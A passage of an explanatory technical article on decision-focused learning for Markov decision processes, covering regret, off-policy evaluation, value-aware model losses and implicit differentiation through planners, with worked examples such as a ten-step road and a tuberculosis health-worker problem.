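# Decision-focused learning of Markov decision processes and of models of other agents

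## What does it mean to learn a model by the plans it produces?

Decision-focused learning trains a predictive model by scoring the plan that a planner makes from its predictions. The score is how well that plan does in the real world, so two models that lead to the same plan get the same score, even if their predictions are very different. The usual practice is instead to fit the model to data as accurately as possible and then plan with it.

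The idea comes from operations research, where analysts have long predicted costs or demands and fed the predictions to an optimiser, a practice called "predict-then-optimize". *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) credits Elmachtoub and Grigas with the loss function that scores a prediction by the cost of the decision it leads to. It also lists several other names for the field, including "task-based learning" and "decision-aware learning". *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to problems in which each decision changes what is possible next.

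### The parts of a Markov decision process

The standard model of such step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' test problems simulates a health worker who checks on tuberculosis patients, because treatment takes a long time and patients lapse. The worker has five patients and thirty days, and can visit one patient a day.

An MDP of this problem has four ingredients:

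- The *state* is the situation at a given moment: which of the five patients are taking their medicine.
- The *action* is what the worker does that day, namely which patient to visit.
- The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here it holds, for every patient, the chance of taking the medicine given what the patient did the day before and whether the worker comes.
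- The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. Here it counts the patients who take their medicine that day.

(Strictly, the worker sees only the patient she visits, so Wang and colleagues replace the state with her beliefs about all five. Nothing below turns on this.)

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "visit whoever has gone longest without a visit". Its *value* is the total reward that it can expect to collect, which for the health worker is a number of patient-days of medicine over the month. In symbols, with $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$,

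$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum finite when the process has no end, and it favours rewards that come soon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. When the number of steps is fixed in advance, $\gamma$ can be 1.

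A *planner* is any procedure that turns a transition model and a reward function into a policy. For small problems, it can find an exact solution by working backwards from the last step, calculating the value of each state and choosing the best action there. For large problems, the planner is more often a reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds a good policy by trial and error in a simulation of the model. Either way, the planner uses only the model and rewards it is given, so if the transition probabilities are wrong, it optimizes the policy for the wrong environment.

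### A road with ten steps

A small MDP shows how much reward a planner can lose when a parameter is wrong. A traveller can take a road with ten steps, each of which succeeds with true probability 0.93. Completing all ten gives a reward of 1, while failing at any step ends the journey with no reward. The alternative is a certain reward of 0.40. There is one state for each number of steps completed and one for failure, and the traveller chooses only at the start. The road has a fixed length, so we don't need to discount.

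The position just before the last step is worth 0.93, the one before that is worth $0.93^2 = 0.865$, and so on back to the start, where the road is worth $0.93^{10} = 0.484$. This is more than 0.40, so the optimal policy takes the road.

Now suppose that the planner has only a prediction of the success probability, and compare two predictions that are each off by 0.03. If the prediction is 0.90, the planner values the road at $0.90^{10} = 0.349$ and takes the sure payment. The traveller gets 0.40 instead of 0.484, a loss of 0.084. If the prediction is 0.96, the planner values the road at $0.96^{10} = 0.665$. This is much too high, but the traveller loses nothing because the planner takes the road, which is the right choice.

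The amount lost is the *regret*: the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy chosen. Writing $\hat\theta$ for the predicted parameters and $\pi_{\hat\theta}$ for the policy that is optimal under them,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\theta) = V_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\hat\theta}).$$

Both terms use the true parameters. The predicted value of the road, whether 0.349 or 0.665, appears in neither term and matters only through the choice it produces.

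| Predicted chance per step | Error | Predicted value of the road | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.349 | sure payment | 0.084 |
| 0.911 | 0.019 | 0.394 | sure payment | 0.084 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 0.484 | road | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.665 | road | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.904 | road | 0 |

The choice changes where the predicted value of the road is exactly 0.40, at a predicted success probability of $0.40^{1/10}$, or about 0.912. Regret is 0.084 for predictions below that point and zero for predictions above it, whereas the squared error varies smoothly and is smallest at 0.93. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, state more generally that true regret is piecewise constant in the predicted parameters, because the policy changes only when a different one becomes optimal. This is a problem for gradient-based training, because the gradient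 of the regret is zero almost everywhere.

A prediction leads to the right choice when it falls on the same side of 0.912 as the true probability, so the table does not show that optimism is better in general. If the true probability had been 0.90, the road would have been worth 0.349, and a traveller relying on a prediction of 0.93 would have taken it at a loss of 0.051.

The same thing happens when there is only one decision to make. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a knapsack with room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predicting values of 1.5 and 3 leads to the right choice, while predicting 2.5 and 2 leads to the wrong one, even though both predictions have the same squared error. The paper also notes that the effect disappears when the prediction is perfect, because regret is then always zero. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space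 Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) makes the more general point that accuracy and decision quality are not inherently at odds. They diverge when the model must make some errors and the training method determines which ones.

### Two ways to train the same model

On a road with plenty of past traffic, a learner could count successes and get close to 0.93. The task is harder on a road that nobody has travelled, which is the usual case in this literature.

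In Wang and colleagues' setup, the learner has a collection of training MDPs. Each has *features*, which are observable facts that correlate with the missing parameters, and *trajectories*, which are records of past states, actions and rewards. For the health worker, each MDP is a group of five patients, the features are patient characteristics, and the trajectories are logs of earlier months. The test MDPs also have features, but their parameters are unknown and the learner may not use any trajectories from them. It must therefore produce a visiting plan for five new patients before observing their behaviour.

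The missing parameters can be in the transition model, as they are here, or in the reward function. In another test problem, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid in which about a fifth of the intermediate cells are cliffs with a heavy penalty. The agent must predict which cells are cliffs from a description of each one.

In both approaches, a model $m_w$ with adjustable weights $w$ takes the features $x$ and returns predicted parameters $\hat\theta = m_w(x)$, which a planner turns into a policy. The approaches differ in the quantity that training improves.

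| | Two-stage learning | Decision-focused learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Minimise a prediction loss: the mismatch between $\hat\theta$ and the records | Maximise the true value of $\pi_{\hat\theta}$, the policy that is optimal in the predicted model |
| When the planner runs | After training | At every training step, and again after training |
| What counts as an error | Any gap between prediction and data | Only a gap that leads to a worse policy |

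In two-stage learning, the prediction loss depends on which part of the model is missing. If the rewards are missing, the loss can be the squared difference between predicted and recorded rewards. If the transition probabilities are missing, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives high probability to what happened. Neither loss includes the planner or the goal, so a two-stage learner would fit the same patient model whether the worker wanted to maximise total doses taken or to avoid long gaps in treatment.

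Decision-focused learning puts the planner inside the training loop. Each step predicts parameters, plans with them, scores the plan and adjusts the weights to improve the next plan's score. Adjusting the weights requires passing a training signal back through the planner, which takes some mathematics. Training is also computationally demanding, since every step solves a planning problem. The division in the table is less clean in practice. Wang and colleagues, for example, also keep the prediction loss in their decision-focused objective, at a weight of 0.1.

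A *decision loss* is a training loss that measures how much value the resulting plan gives up, and regret is the standard one. Liu uses the term for regret, whereas *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022) uses it for the objective value of the decision under the true parameters, with no benchmark subtracted. The difference seldom matters for training. The benchmark is the value of the best possible policy, which does not depend on the prediction, so minimising regret is equivalent to maximising the value of the chosen policy. Liu cautions that the benchmark must be kept when the true costs are only partly observable or when an adversary sets them in response to the decision.

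### Scoring a policy from old records

All of this assumes that a policy's true value can be determined. Zhao and colleagues assume that the true transition probabilities and rewards of every training MDP are available, so the learner can compute the value directly. Wang and colleagues instead have records of what happened under an earlier policy, which they must use to score a new policy that nobody has tried.

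The score cannot come from the predicted model, because a learner would then improve its score by inflating its predictions. For example, a prediction of 0.96 gives the road a value of 0.665, and raising the prediction to 0.99 raises that value to 0.904.

*Off-policy evaluation* is the task of estimating how well a policy would do from records made under another policy. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it is needed because trying out a policy may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. They describe two main families of methods. The first fits an MDP to the records and uses it to compute the policy's value. Its estimates are fairly stable, but the fitted model's errors affect them by an amount that is hard to measure. The second, *importance sampling*, reweights the records so that they look as if the new policy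 had produced them.

Suppose that 200 past travellers each tossed a coin to choose between the ten-step road and the sure payment, that 100 of them took the road, and that 48 of those arrived. We can reweight these records to score a policy that always takes the road. The policy takes the road with probability 1 and the past travellers took it with probability 0.5, so each road trip gets a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$ and each sure payment a weight of zero. The estimate is $2 \times 48 / 200 = 0.48$, close to the true 0.484, and it doesn't require estimating the success rate of any single step. However, it is noisy, with a standard error of roughly 0.06 compared with a true advantage over the sure payment of 0.084. If all 200 travellers had taken the payment, the records would contain no evidence about the road.

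With many decisions in a row the weights multiply. For a trajectory up to time $t$ the weight is

$$\rho_t = \prod_{t' \le t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\pi_{\text{beh}}(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{beh}}$ the *behaviour policy*, the one that produced the records. If the earlier health worker picked one of five patients at random each day and the new policy picks a definite one, every day of agreement multiplies the weight by five and the first disagreement sets it to zero. A log that agreed on all thirty days would carry a weight of about $10^{21}$, and almost no log would agree. This is the main weakness of importance sampling: as Jiang and Li note, its variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their own estimator combines the two families, using a fitted model to steady the reweighted records.

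Wang and colleagues use a more cautious variant of importance sampling. They weight each day's reward by the agreement up to that day, divide by the sum of the weights so that one extreme log cannot inflate the total, and subtract a penalty that grows as the number of logs with real influence shrinks. The penalty discourages the learner from moving towards policies for which the records provide little evidence. Even so, the learner in this setting maximises an estimate from a limited set of logs, which only approximates the "true value" in the definition of decision-focused learning.

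In all these examples, the unknown is a fact about the environment, such as a patient's habits or the chance of completing a step. It may also be the behaviour of another agent, such as a poacher or another driver, or the reward function of the person for whom the agent acts. The discussion covers the three cases in that order. In the first two, the planner's own goal is fixed, so plans can be scored against it, but in the third, the reward function needed to score them is unknown.

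## Why can a less accurate model give a better plan?

A perfectly accurate model leads to an optimal plan, so a less accurate model can give a better plan only when the more accurate one also contains errors. Errors can remain after training because the model is too simple to represent the truth or because there is too little data to learn it. In either case, decision-focused learning can have an advantage only because one error can change the plan while an equally large error elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

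### Three causes

A *misspecified* model cannot match the truth with any parameter values, so training determines which parts it gets wrong. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity $x$ changes at each step by $a - a^3$ plus noise, where $a$ is the action and $x$ is the reward. The model assumes that the change is linear, $\beta a$. The learner must choose between three policies, each of which always takes a different one of the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58.

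The best of the three policies is 0.58, which raises $x$ by 0.385 per step on average. The recorded actions are spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, and the cubic term dominates near the ends of that range. The slope with the smallest squared error is therefore −0.35, and a planner using it picks −0.58, the worst policy. A slope of 0.66 predicts the effects of all three policies correctly, but its mean squared error is about four times as large (1.03 against 0.26, excluding noise). Most of the extra error is at large actions that none of the three policies takes.

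Murphy considers misspecification nearly universal, since a simple agent cannot fully capture its environment. Sometimes modelers choose a simple model deliberately. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, point out that simple models suit healthcare because they need less data and clinicians can inspect them. If the goal is to avoid low blood pressure and the model can't predict everything, decision-focused training gives priority to predicting blood pressure.

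*Scarce data* leave errors even when the model could represent the true dynamics. In another of Amad and van der Schaar's examples, $x$ changes by $a$ plus a random disturbance with variance 25, and the recorded actions lie between −1 and 1. If a straight line were fitted to 100 such records, its slope would have a standard error of about 0.87. The true slope is 1, so roughly one fit in eight would have the wrong sign. The neural networks they trained on squared error ranked two policies correctly in only 13 of 20 runs. More data would fix this, because the disturbance is independent of the action.

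Networks trained to rank the policies got the order right every time in these small examples, but their training used the policies' true values, which the records did not contain. A decision-focused learner normally has to score its plans from the same scarce records that any other learner would use. It can't recover information missing from those records, but it may be able to shift the remaining errors to where they harm the plan less.

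The *unequal consequences* of errors are clearest when the state has a large irrelevant part. Amad and van der Schaar built a system in which one variable swings between −500 and 500 without affecting the reward, while another determines the reward but moves by at most 0.01 per step. They used a network too narrow to represent both. Squared error depends almost entirely on the large variable, and networks trained to minimize it identified the better of two policies in only 20% of runs. Murphy gives a more familiar example, in which a model that predicts images may reproduce the background well but miss a small moving object, because the background has more pixels.

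### What accuracy guarantees

An accurate enough model does give a good plan, and the *simulation lemma* states how accurate it must be. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, prove a version with explicit constants. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and that every predicted reward is within $\epsilon_r$ of the true one. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the absolute errors in the probabilities of the next states add up to at most $\epsilon_p$. Then

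$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q^*(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,a)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_p\, r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\hat{Q}$ is the same quantity computed in the model. The same argument bounds the error in the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that is optimal in the model loses at most twice that bound in reality.

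The squared factor has two sources. A wrong transition probability makes the planner misestimate the value of the whole future, which can be as large as $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The planner can repeat that mistake at every step, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 and the second term is $4{,}950\,\epsilon_p r_{\max}$. Moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another makes $\epsilon_p = 0.02$ and the bound $99\,r_{\max}$. No policy can be worth more than $100\,r_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 1% of that range requires $\epsilon_p$ of about 0.0002.

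The lemma describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. On the ten-step road, for example, a prediction that was 0.06 too high caused no loss. The lemma also depends on the largest error over all states and actions, whereas a likelihood loss averages over the records. The training loss can therefore be low even if $\epsilon_p$ is large because of errors in a state that rarely appears in the records.

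Two-stage and decision-focused learning lead to equally good plans when the model class contains the true model and there is ample data covering every state and action. Maximum likelihood then recovers the true model, whose optimal policy has zero regret, so decision-focused learning can't improve on it. Decision-focused learning may still arrive at a different model, because many models can have the same optimal policy. Nikishin and colleagues tested the role of the model class in an MDP with two states and two actions, using exact probabilities to rule out the effect of scarce data. Decision-focused training gave higher returns when they limited the magnitude of the model's parameters enough that it could no longer represent the true MDP.

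### Getting the values right instead of the states

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fitting the full transition probabilities is "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem. A planner that works with values uses those probabilities in one place, the *Bellman update*:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

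This takes a current estimate $v$ of how good each state is and improves it by looking one step ahead under the policy $\pi$. Repeating the update eventually gives the policy's true value. The transition model $p$ affects the result only through the expected value of the next state, so *value-aware model learning* trains the model $\hat{p}$ to reduce the error in that expectation:

$$\left|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v(s')\right|.$$

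If two next states have the same value, a model can confuse them without making the plan worse. In a world with 68 states, a fully accurate model must get 67 independent probabilities right for each state and action, but planning with a single value function uses only one combination of them, the expected value of the next state. Nobody knows the right value function before planning, so Farahmand and colleagues train the model to keep its error small for whichever value function in a chosen set makes that error largest.

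In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) start with a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ that matter for planning. They call two models *value equivalent* if their Bellman updates $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ agree for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are value equivalent to the true model. With all policies and all functions included, only the true model remains, or none if the model class doesn't contain it.

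Their worked example has three states. Moving into state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, where the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. The model must give states 1 and 3 equal probability after either action, which is wrong for $a$. The table shows the probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3.

| | After action $a$ | After action $b$ | Better action |
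|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $b$ |
| Closest to value equivalence | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |

The agent should return to state 1 as often as possible, so only the first number in each triple matters. The maximum likelihood model matches the chance of reaching state 2 exactly but is off by 0.3 on the chance of returning to state 1. The agent therefore chooses $b$, which earns 0.625 per step in the long run, compared with 0.714 for $a$. The value-trained model leads to the right choice, even though it gives zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time and so has the lowest possible likelihood.

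Value equivalence is stricter than decision-focused learning because it requires correct Bellman updates, and so correct values when its sets of policies and functions are large enough, whereas zero regret requires only the right choice. Nikishin and colleagues bound the value error of their own decision-trained model by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in its Bellman update. The simulation lemma has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but $\epsilon$ is an error in value and can be as large as the sum of many rewards. The new bound is therefore an improvement only when training makes $\epsilon$ small while leaving the transition probabilities wrong.

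Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood on Four Rooms (a 68-state maze), Catch (moving a paddle under a falling ball) and cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart). They collected data with random actions and limited the models' capacity. Value-equivalent training gave better policies in the settings they report, especially when capacity was most limited. They also argue that value equivalence underlies MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

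Later results are more mixed. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that value-aware losses had brought little practical gain despite the theory behind them, and proposes weighting ordinary squared error by how steeply the value function changes. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues show that the whole family of value-aware losses, including MuZero's, is uncalibrated as normally used. This means that minimising the loss is not guaranteed to give the correct answer.

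The three-state example shows one way for this to happen. Suppose training draws a next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and that of the recorded next state. Let state 1 be worth 1 and the others 0. If the true chance of returning to state 1 is 0.6 and the model's is $q$, the expected loss is $0.4q + 0.6(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 1$. The loss is also smallest at $q = 1$ for an action whose true chance is 0.9, so a planner could not distinguish the two actions. Averaging the value over the model's possible next states before squaring the difference removes the problem.

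### Does likelihood predict reward?

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) measures how well predictive accuracy tracks performance. Lambert and colleagues use *objective mismatch* to mean training a model on one objective and using it for another. They trace the practice to engineering, where analysts traditionally collect enough data to cover every state and action before fitting a model. A reinforcement learning agent instead gathers most of its data along the routes it takes towards its goal.

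"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the likelihood of 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, with the reward that a planner earned using each model. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn higher reward. The relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data covering all of it, so a model's average accuracy over the whole state space was not informative about reward.

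They also tested the planner after each pass through the training data. For the probabilistic cart-pole models, reward was highest at a very different point in training from where validation loss was lowest. Stopping at the lowest validation loss, as is usual, would therefore have reduced the reward somewhat.

One experiment started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Adjusting only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood. This shows that a model can have a higher likelihood and still earn a much lower reward, but a deliberate search is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models.

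Their remedy was to give more weight to data near the optimal trajectory. This helped when training sets were small, but it requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance. Training on points too close to that trajectory also hurt, because the model was then unreliable whenever the agent strayed from it. A 2023 survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still describes how best to learn a model as an open question.

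### Training a model to rank policies

Sometimes the user already has a list of policies and wants to compare them. One tool for this is a *digital twin*, a virtual model of a real system, such as a patient, on which the user can simulate each policy before choosing. Amad and van der Schaar train a digital twin to rank candidate policies correctly rather than to produce a single good policy.

They first estimate each candidate's value from records by *fitted Q-evaluation*, which is a form of off-policy evaluation that learns a value function for each policy by regression. They then train the twin on

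$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is the usual prediction loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is high when the twin orders pairs of policies differently from the estimates. Pairs with nearly equal estimated values count for little. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.1, so prediction kept most of the weight and the simulations stayed realistic enough for a person to inspect.

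The main tests used six simulated control tasks, five neural network architectures and six candidate policies per task. A further test used a cancer simulator, first with five treatment plans and then with 11 policies that the twin was not trained on. Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. Each cell shows the result for ordinary likelihood training first and ranking-based training second.

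| Test | Regret | Rank correlation | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six control tasks, average | 4.08 → 1.88 | 0.45 → 0.66 | 1.21 → 1.41 |
| Cancer, five training plans | 59.56 → 26.96 | 0.10 → 0.64 | 0.329 → 0.334 |
| Cancer, 11 unseen policies | 95.88 → 49.27 | 0.40 → 0.50 | not given |

Regret on the control tasks fell by 54% while prediction error rose by 17%. These networks were large enough that they might have represented the true dynamics, so the benefit extends beyond obviously misspecified models. The evidence from unseen policies is weaker because the two regrets each have a standard error of about 18 and the gain in rank correlation is small.

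A loss that accounts for values does not guarantee a better ranking. Amad and van der Schaar adapted the gradient-weighted loss of 2022 to recorded data, and it led to higher regret than the best likelihood-trained network on all six control tasks. The loss was originally designed for agents that can keep collecting data.

The best ranking-trained twin had lower regret than fitted Q-evaluation alone on three of the control tasks and higher regret on the other three, so a user who only wants a ranking may not need a twin. The twin adds a simulated course of events that a clinician can examine and reject if it looks impossible. However, errors in the value estimates can carry over to the twin, especially for policies that the records barely cover. The control experiments largely avoided this problem by running every candidate policy to produce the records, which a hospital comparing untried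 treatments could not do.

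## How does a training signal pass through a planner?

A predictive model usually learns by following a *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the training score changes as each weight changes. In decision-focused learning, the weights $w$ affect the score through the predicted parameters $\theta$ and then the policy $\pi^*$, so the chain rule multiplies three rates of change:

$$\frac{d\,\text{Eval}(\pi^*)}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{Eval}(\pi^*)}{d\pi^*}\;\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta}\;\frac{d\theta}{dw}.$$

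Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the predicted parameters, which may differ from the optimal policy for the true ones. Standard neural network software computes $d\theta/dw$, and the derivative of the evaluation follows from its formula. The maternal health programme in *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) uses the same chain of derivatives, with an extra factor for the priority scores its planner computes.

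The middle term, $d\pi^*/d\theta$, is difficult. Like the gradient of regret, it is zero almost everywhere, because the optimal policy changes only in abrupt jumps. There is also no formula for the policy, because the planner is often a long search. In the health-worker problem, for example, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network for 10,000 iterations to find a policy for a single predicted MDP.

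### Softening the choice on the ten-step road

The usual remedy for the abrupt switch is to let the planner choose at random, with better options more likely. On the ten-step road, the planner compares the predicted value $p^{10}$ with the sure payment of 0.40. A softened planner takes the road with probability

$$P(\text{road}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{p^{10} - 0.40}{0.05}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

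This is one half when the two options look equally good, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the gap grows. The constant 0.05 is the *temperature*. A lower temperature brings the result closer to 0 or 1 for the same gap.

The road is really worth 0.484, so the softened policy has a true value of $0.40 + 0.084\,P(\text{road})$. The gradient with respect to the prediction is

$$\frac{dV}{dp} = 0.084 \times \frac{P(1-P)}{0.05} \times 10p^9.$$

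The 0.084 is the true advantage of the road, and the rest is the middle term of the chain rule. The last term is 1 because there are no network weights here.

| Predicted chance per step | P(road) | True value of softened policy | Middle term | Gradient of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.003 | 0.400 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.264 | 0.422 | 15.0 | 1.26 |
| 0.93 | 0.843 | 0.471 | 13.8 | 1.16 |
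| 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.484 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

When the prediction is 0.90, one step of gradient ascent with step size 0.01 raises it to 0.9126. This is just past the switching point of 0.9124, so the step corrects the decision even though the prediction is still too low.

A prediction of 0.96 is too high, but the gradient there is still positive, so training moves the prediction further from the true 0.93. The gradient is positive even at 0.93, because a softened planner with the correct prediction still fails to choose the road 16% of the time, and raising the prediction reduces that rate. Training on value alone would therefore push the prediction towards 1. This does not harm the traveller in the present choice, but the model would lead to bad decisions about a sure payment of 0.60.

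The gradient is also tiny at 0.80, where the planner makes the wrong choice and a correction would be useful. Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At a temperature of 0.01, the gradient at 0.90 falls from 1.26 to 0.19. Raising the temperature spreads the signal more widely, but the training policy then resembles the final one less. Wang and colleagues point out that the softening is needed only during training, and that any planner can use the finished model.

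### Differentiating the solution instead of the search

*Implicit differentiation* computes how a solution changes with its inputs by differentiating the conditions that the solution satisfies, regardless of how the planner found the solution.

Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the planner's objective in the predicted model. If $J$ is smooth, its slope at the best policy is zero:

$$\nabla_\pi J_\theta(\pi^*) = 0.$$

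A small change in $\theta$ affects this slope directly, and also indirectly by moving $\pi^*$. The two effects must cancel for the slope to remain zero, so

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J + \nabla^2_\pi J\,\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\nabla^2_\pi J\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J.$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_\pi J$, called the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the objective curves around its peak. The other matrix measures how much a change in the parameters tilts the objective. A given tilt moves the peak less when the objective curves more sharply.

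The softened road provides a check. Its choice probability is the exact optimum for a planner that receives a small bonus for randomness:

$$J = P\,p^{10} + (1-P)\,0.40 + 0.05\,\big[-P\ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)\big].$$

At a prediction of 0.90, the curvature of $J$ in $P$, $-0.05/(P(1-P))$, is −0.2575, and the tilt, $10p^9$, is 3.874. Dividing the tilt by the curvature and changing the sign gives 15.0, which matches the middle term in the table.

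Wang and colleagues apply the formula to two different objectives. In the *policy-gradient* version, $J$ is the expected discounted reward and $\pi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. In the *Bellman* version, the planner minimises half the mean squared *Bellman error*, where the error along a trajectory is

$$\delta = \sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big[Q(s,a) - R_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

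This compares the estimated value $Q$ of each action with the value obtained by looking one step ahead. $\pi$ then stands for the parameters of $Q$, from which the planner derives its policy.

### Estimating the derivatives of a large policy

Both objectives are averages over all possible trajectories, which are far too many to enumerate. Wang and colleagues estimate the derivatives by simulating trajectories in the predicted model, which requires no new data. For the policy-gradient version, they define

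$$\Phi_\theta(\tau,\pi) = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^j R_\theta(s_j,a_j)\,\log\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

for each trajectory $\tau$, and prove that

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\pi}J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\nabla_\pi\Phi\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)^\top + \nabla^2_{\theta\pi}\Phi\Big],$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory. The first term reflects changes in which trajectories occur, and the second reflects changes in the rewards along them. If only the transition probabilities are missing, the second term is zero. If only the rewards are missing, the first term is zero. A similar formula gives the Hessian. In the experiments, 100 simulated trajectories were used for each estimate.

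The Hessian is still a problem because of its size. For a park with 20 sites, the planner's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and roughly 6,800 weights, so its Hessian has about 46 million entries. Wang and colleagues approximate it as

$$\nabla^2_\pi J \approx UV^\top + cI,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have one column per simulated trajectory and $I$ is the identity matrix. The columns contain only first derivatives, which are cheap to compute, and the constant $c$ replaces the expensive second derivatives. The *Woodbury identity* then gives the inverse:

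$$\left(UV^\top + cI\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{c}I - \frac{1}{c}\,U\left(cI + V^\top U\right)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the identity requires a plus. With 100 trajectories, the matrix to invert is only 100 by 100. Training with the full Hessian would have taken more than a day.

The *identity approximation* takes even less computation because it drops $UV^\top$ and treats the curvature as constant. In the road example with $c = -1$, the gradient would be 0.33 at a prediction of 0.90 and 0.58 at 0.96. The second gradient would be ten times the exact value, so the learner would change the prediction most where it already leads to the right choice.

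The formula also requires an exact optimum, which reinforcement learning rarely finds. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting error in the gradient is bounded if the objective is smooth and the Hessian is far from singular, meaning that no direction is nearly flat. Zhao and colleagues warn that the equations can become poorly conditioned as the discount factor approaches 1, and avoid them by writing the MDP as a linear programme.

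### Keeping some of the prediction loss

Wang and colleagues keep the prediction loss in their objective, with a weight of 0.1, to stabilise training. Gradient ascent can get stuck in the evaluation's many local optima, and the gradient is noisy because it depends on simulated trajectories. In the snare-finding test, a small amount of prediction loss usually helped, while too much made the method resemble two-stage learning and sometimes reduced performance. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) also combines the two losses, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to how training behaves on the complicated surface of the decision loss.

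On the ten-step road, this addition also stops the prediction from rising towards 1. If the prediction loss is the expected negative log-likelihood per step and has a weight of 0.1, the two gradients balance at a prediction of about 0.958. This is still above the true 0.93, but the softened planner now takes the road 99% of the time.

### The three tests by Wang and colleagues

The tests cover one problem with missing rewards and two with missing transition probabilities:

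- **Gridworld.** This is the grid with hidden cliffs. The agent has 20 steps to reach a safe cell worth about 5, and cliffs cost about 10 each.
- **Snare finding.** A ranger visits one of 20 sites at each step, earning 1 for removing a snare and losing 1 otherwise. Poachers are very likely to set snares at a fifth of the sites and unlikely to do so at the rest. The ranger must predict the probability for each site.
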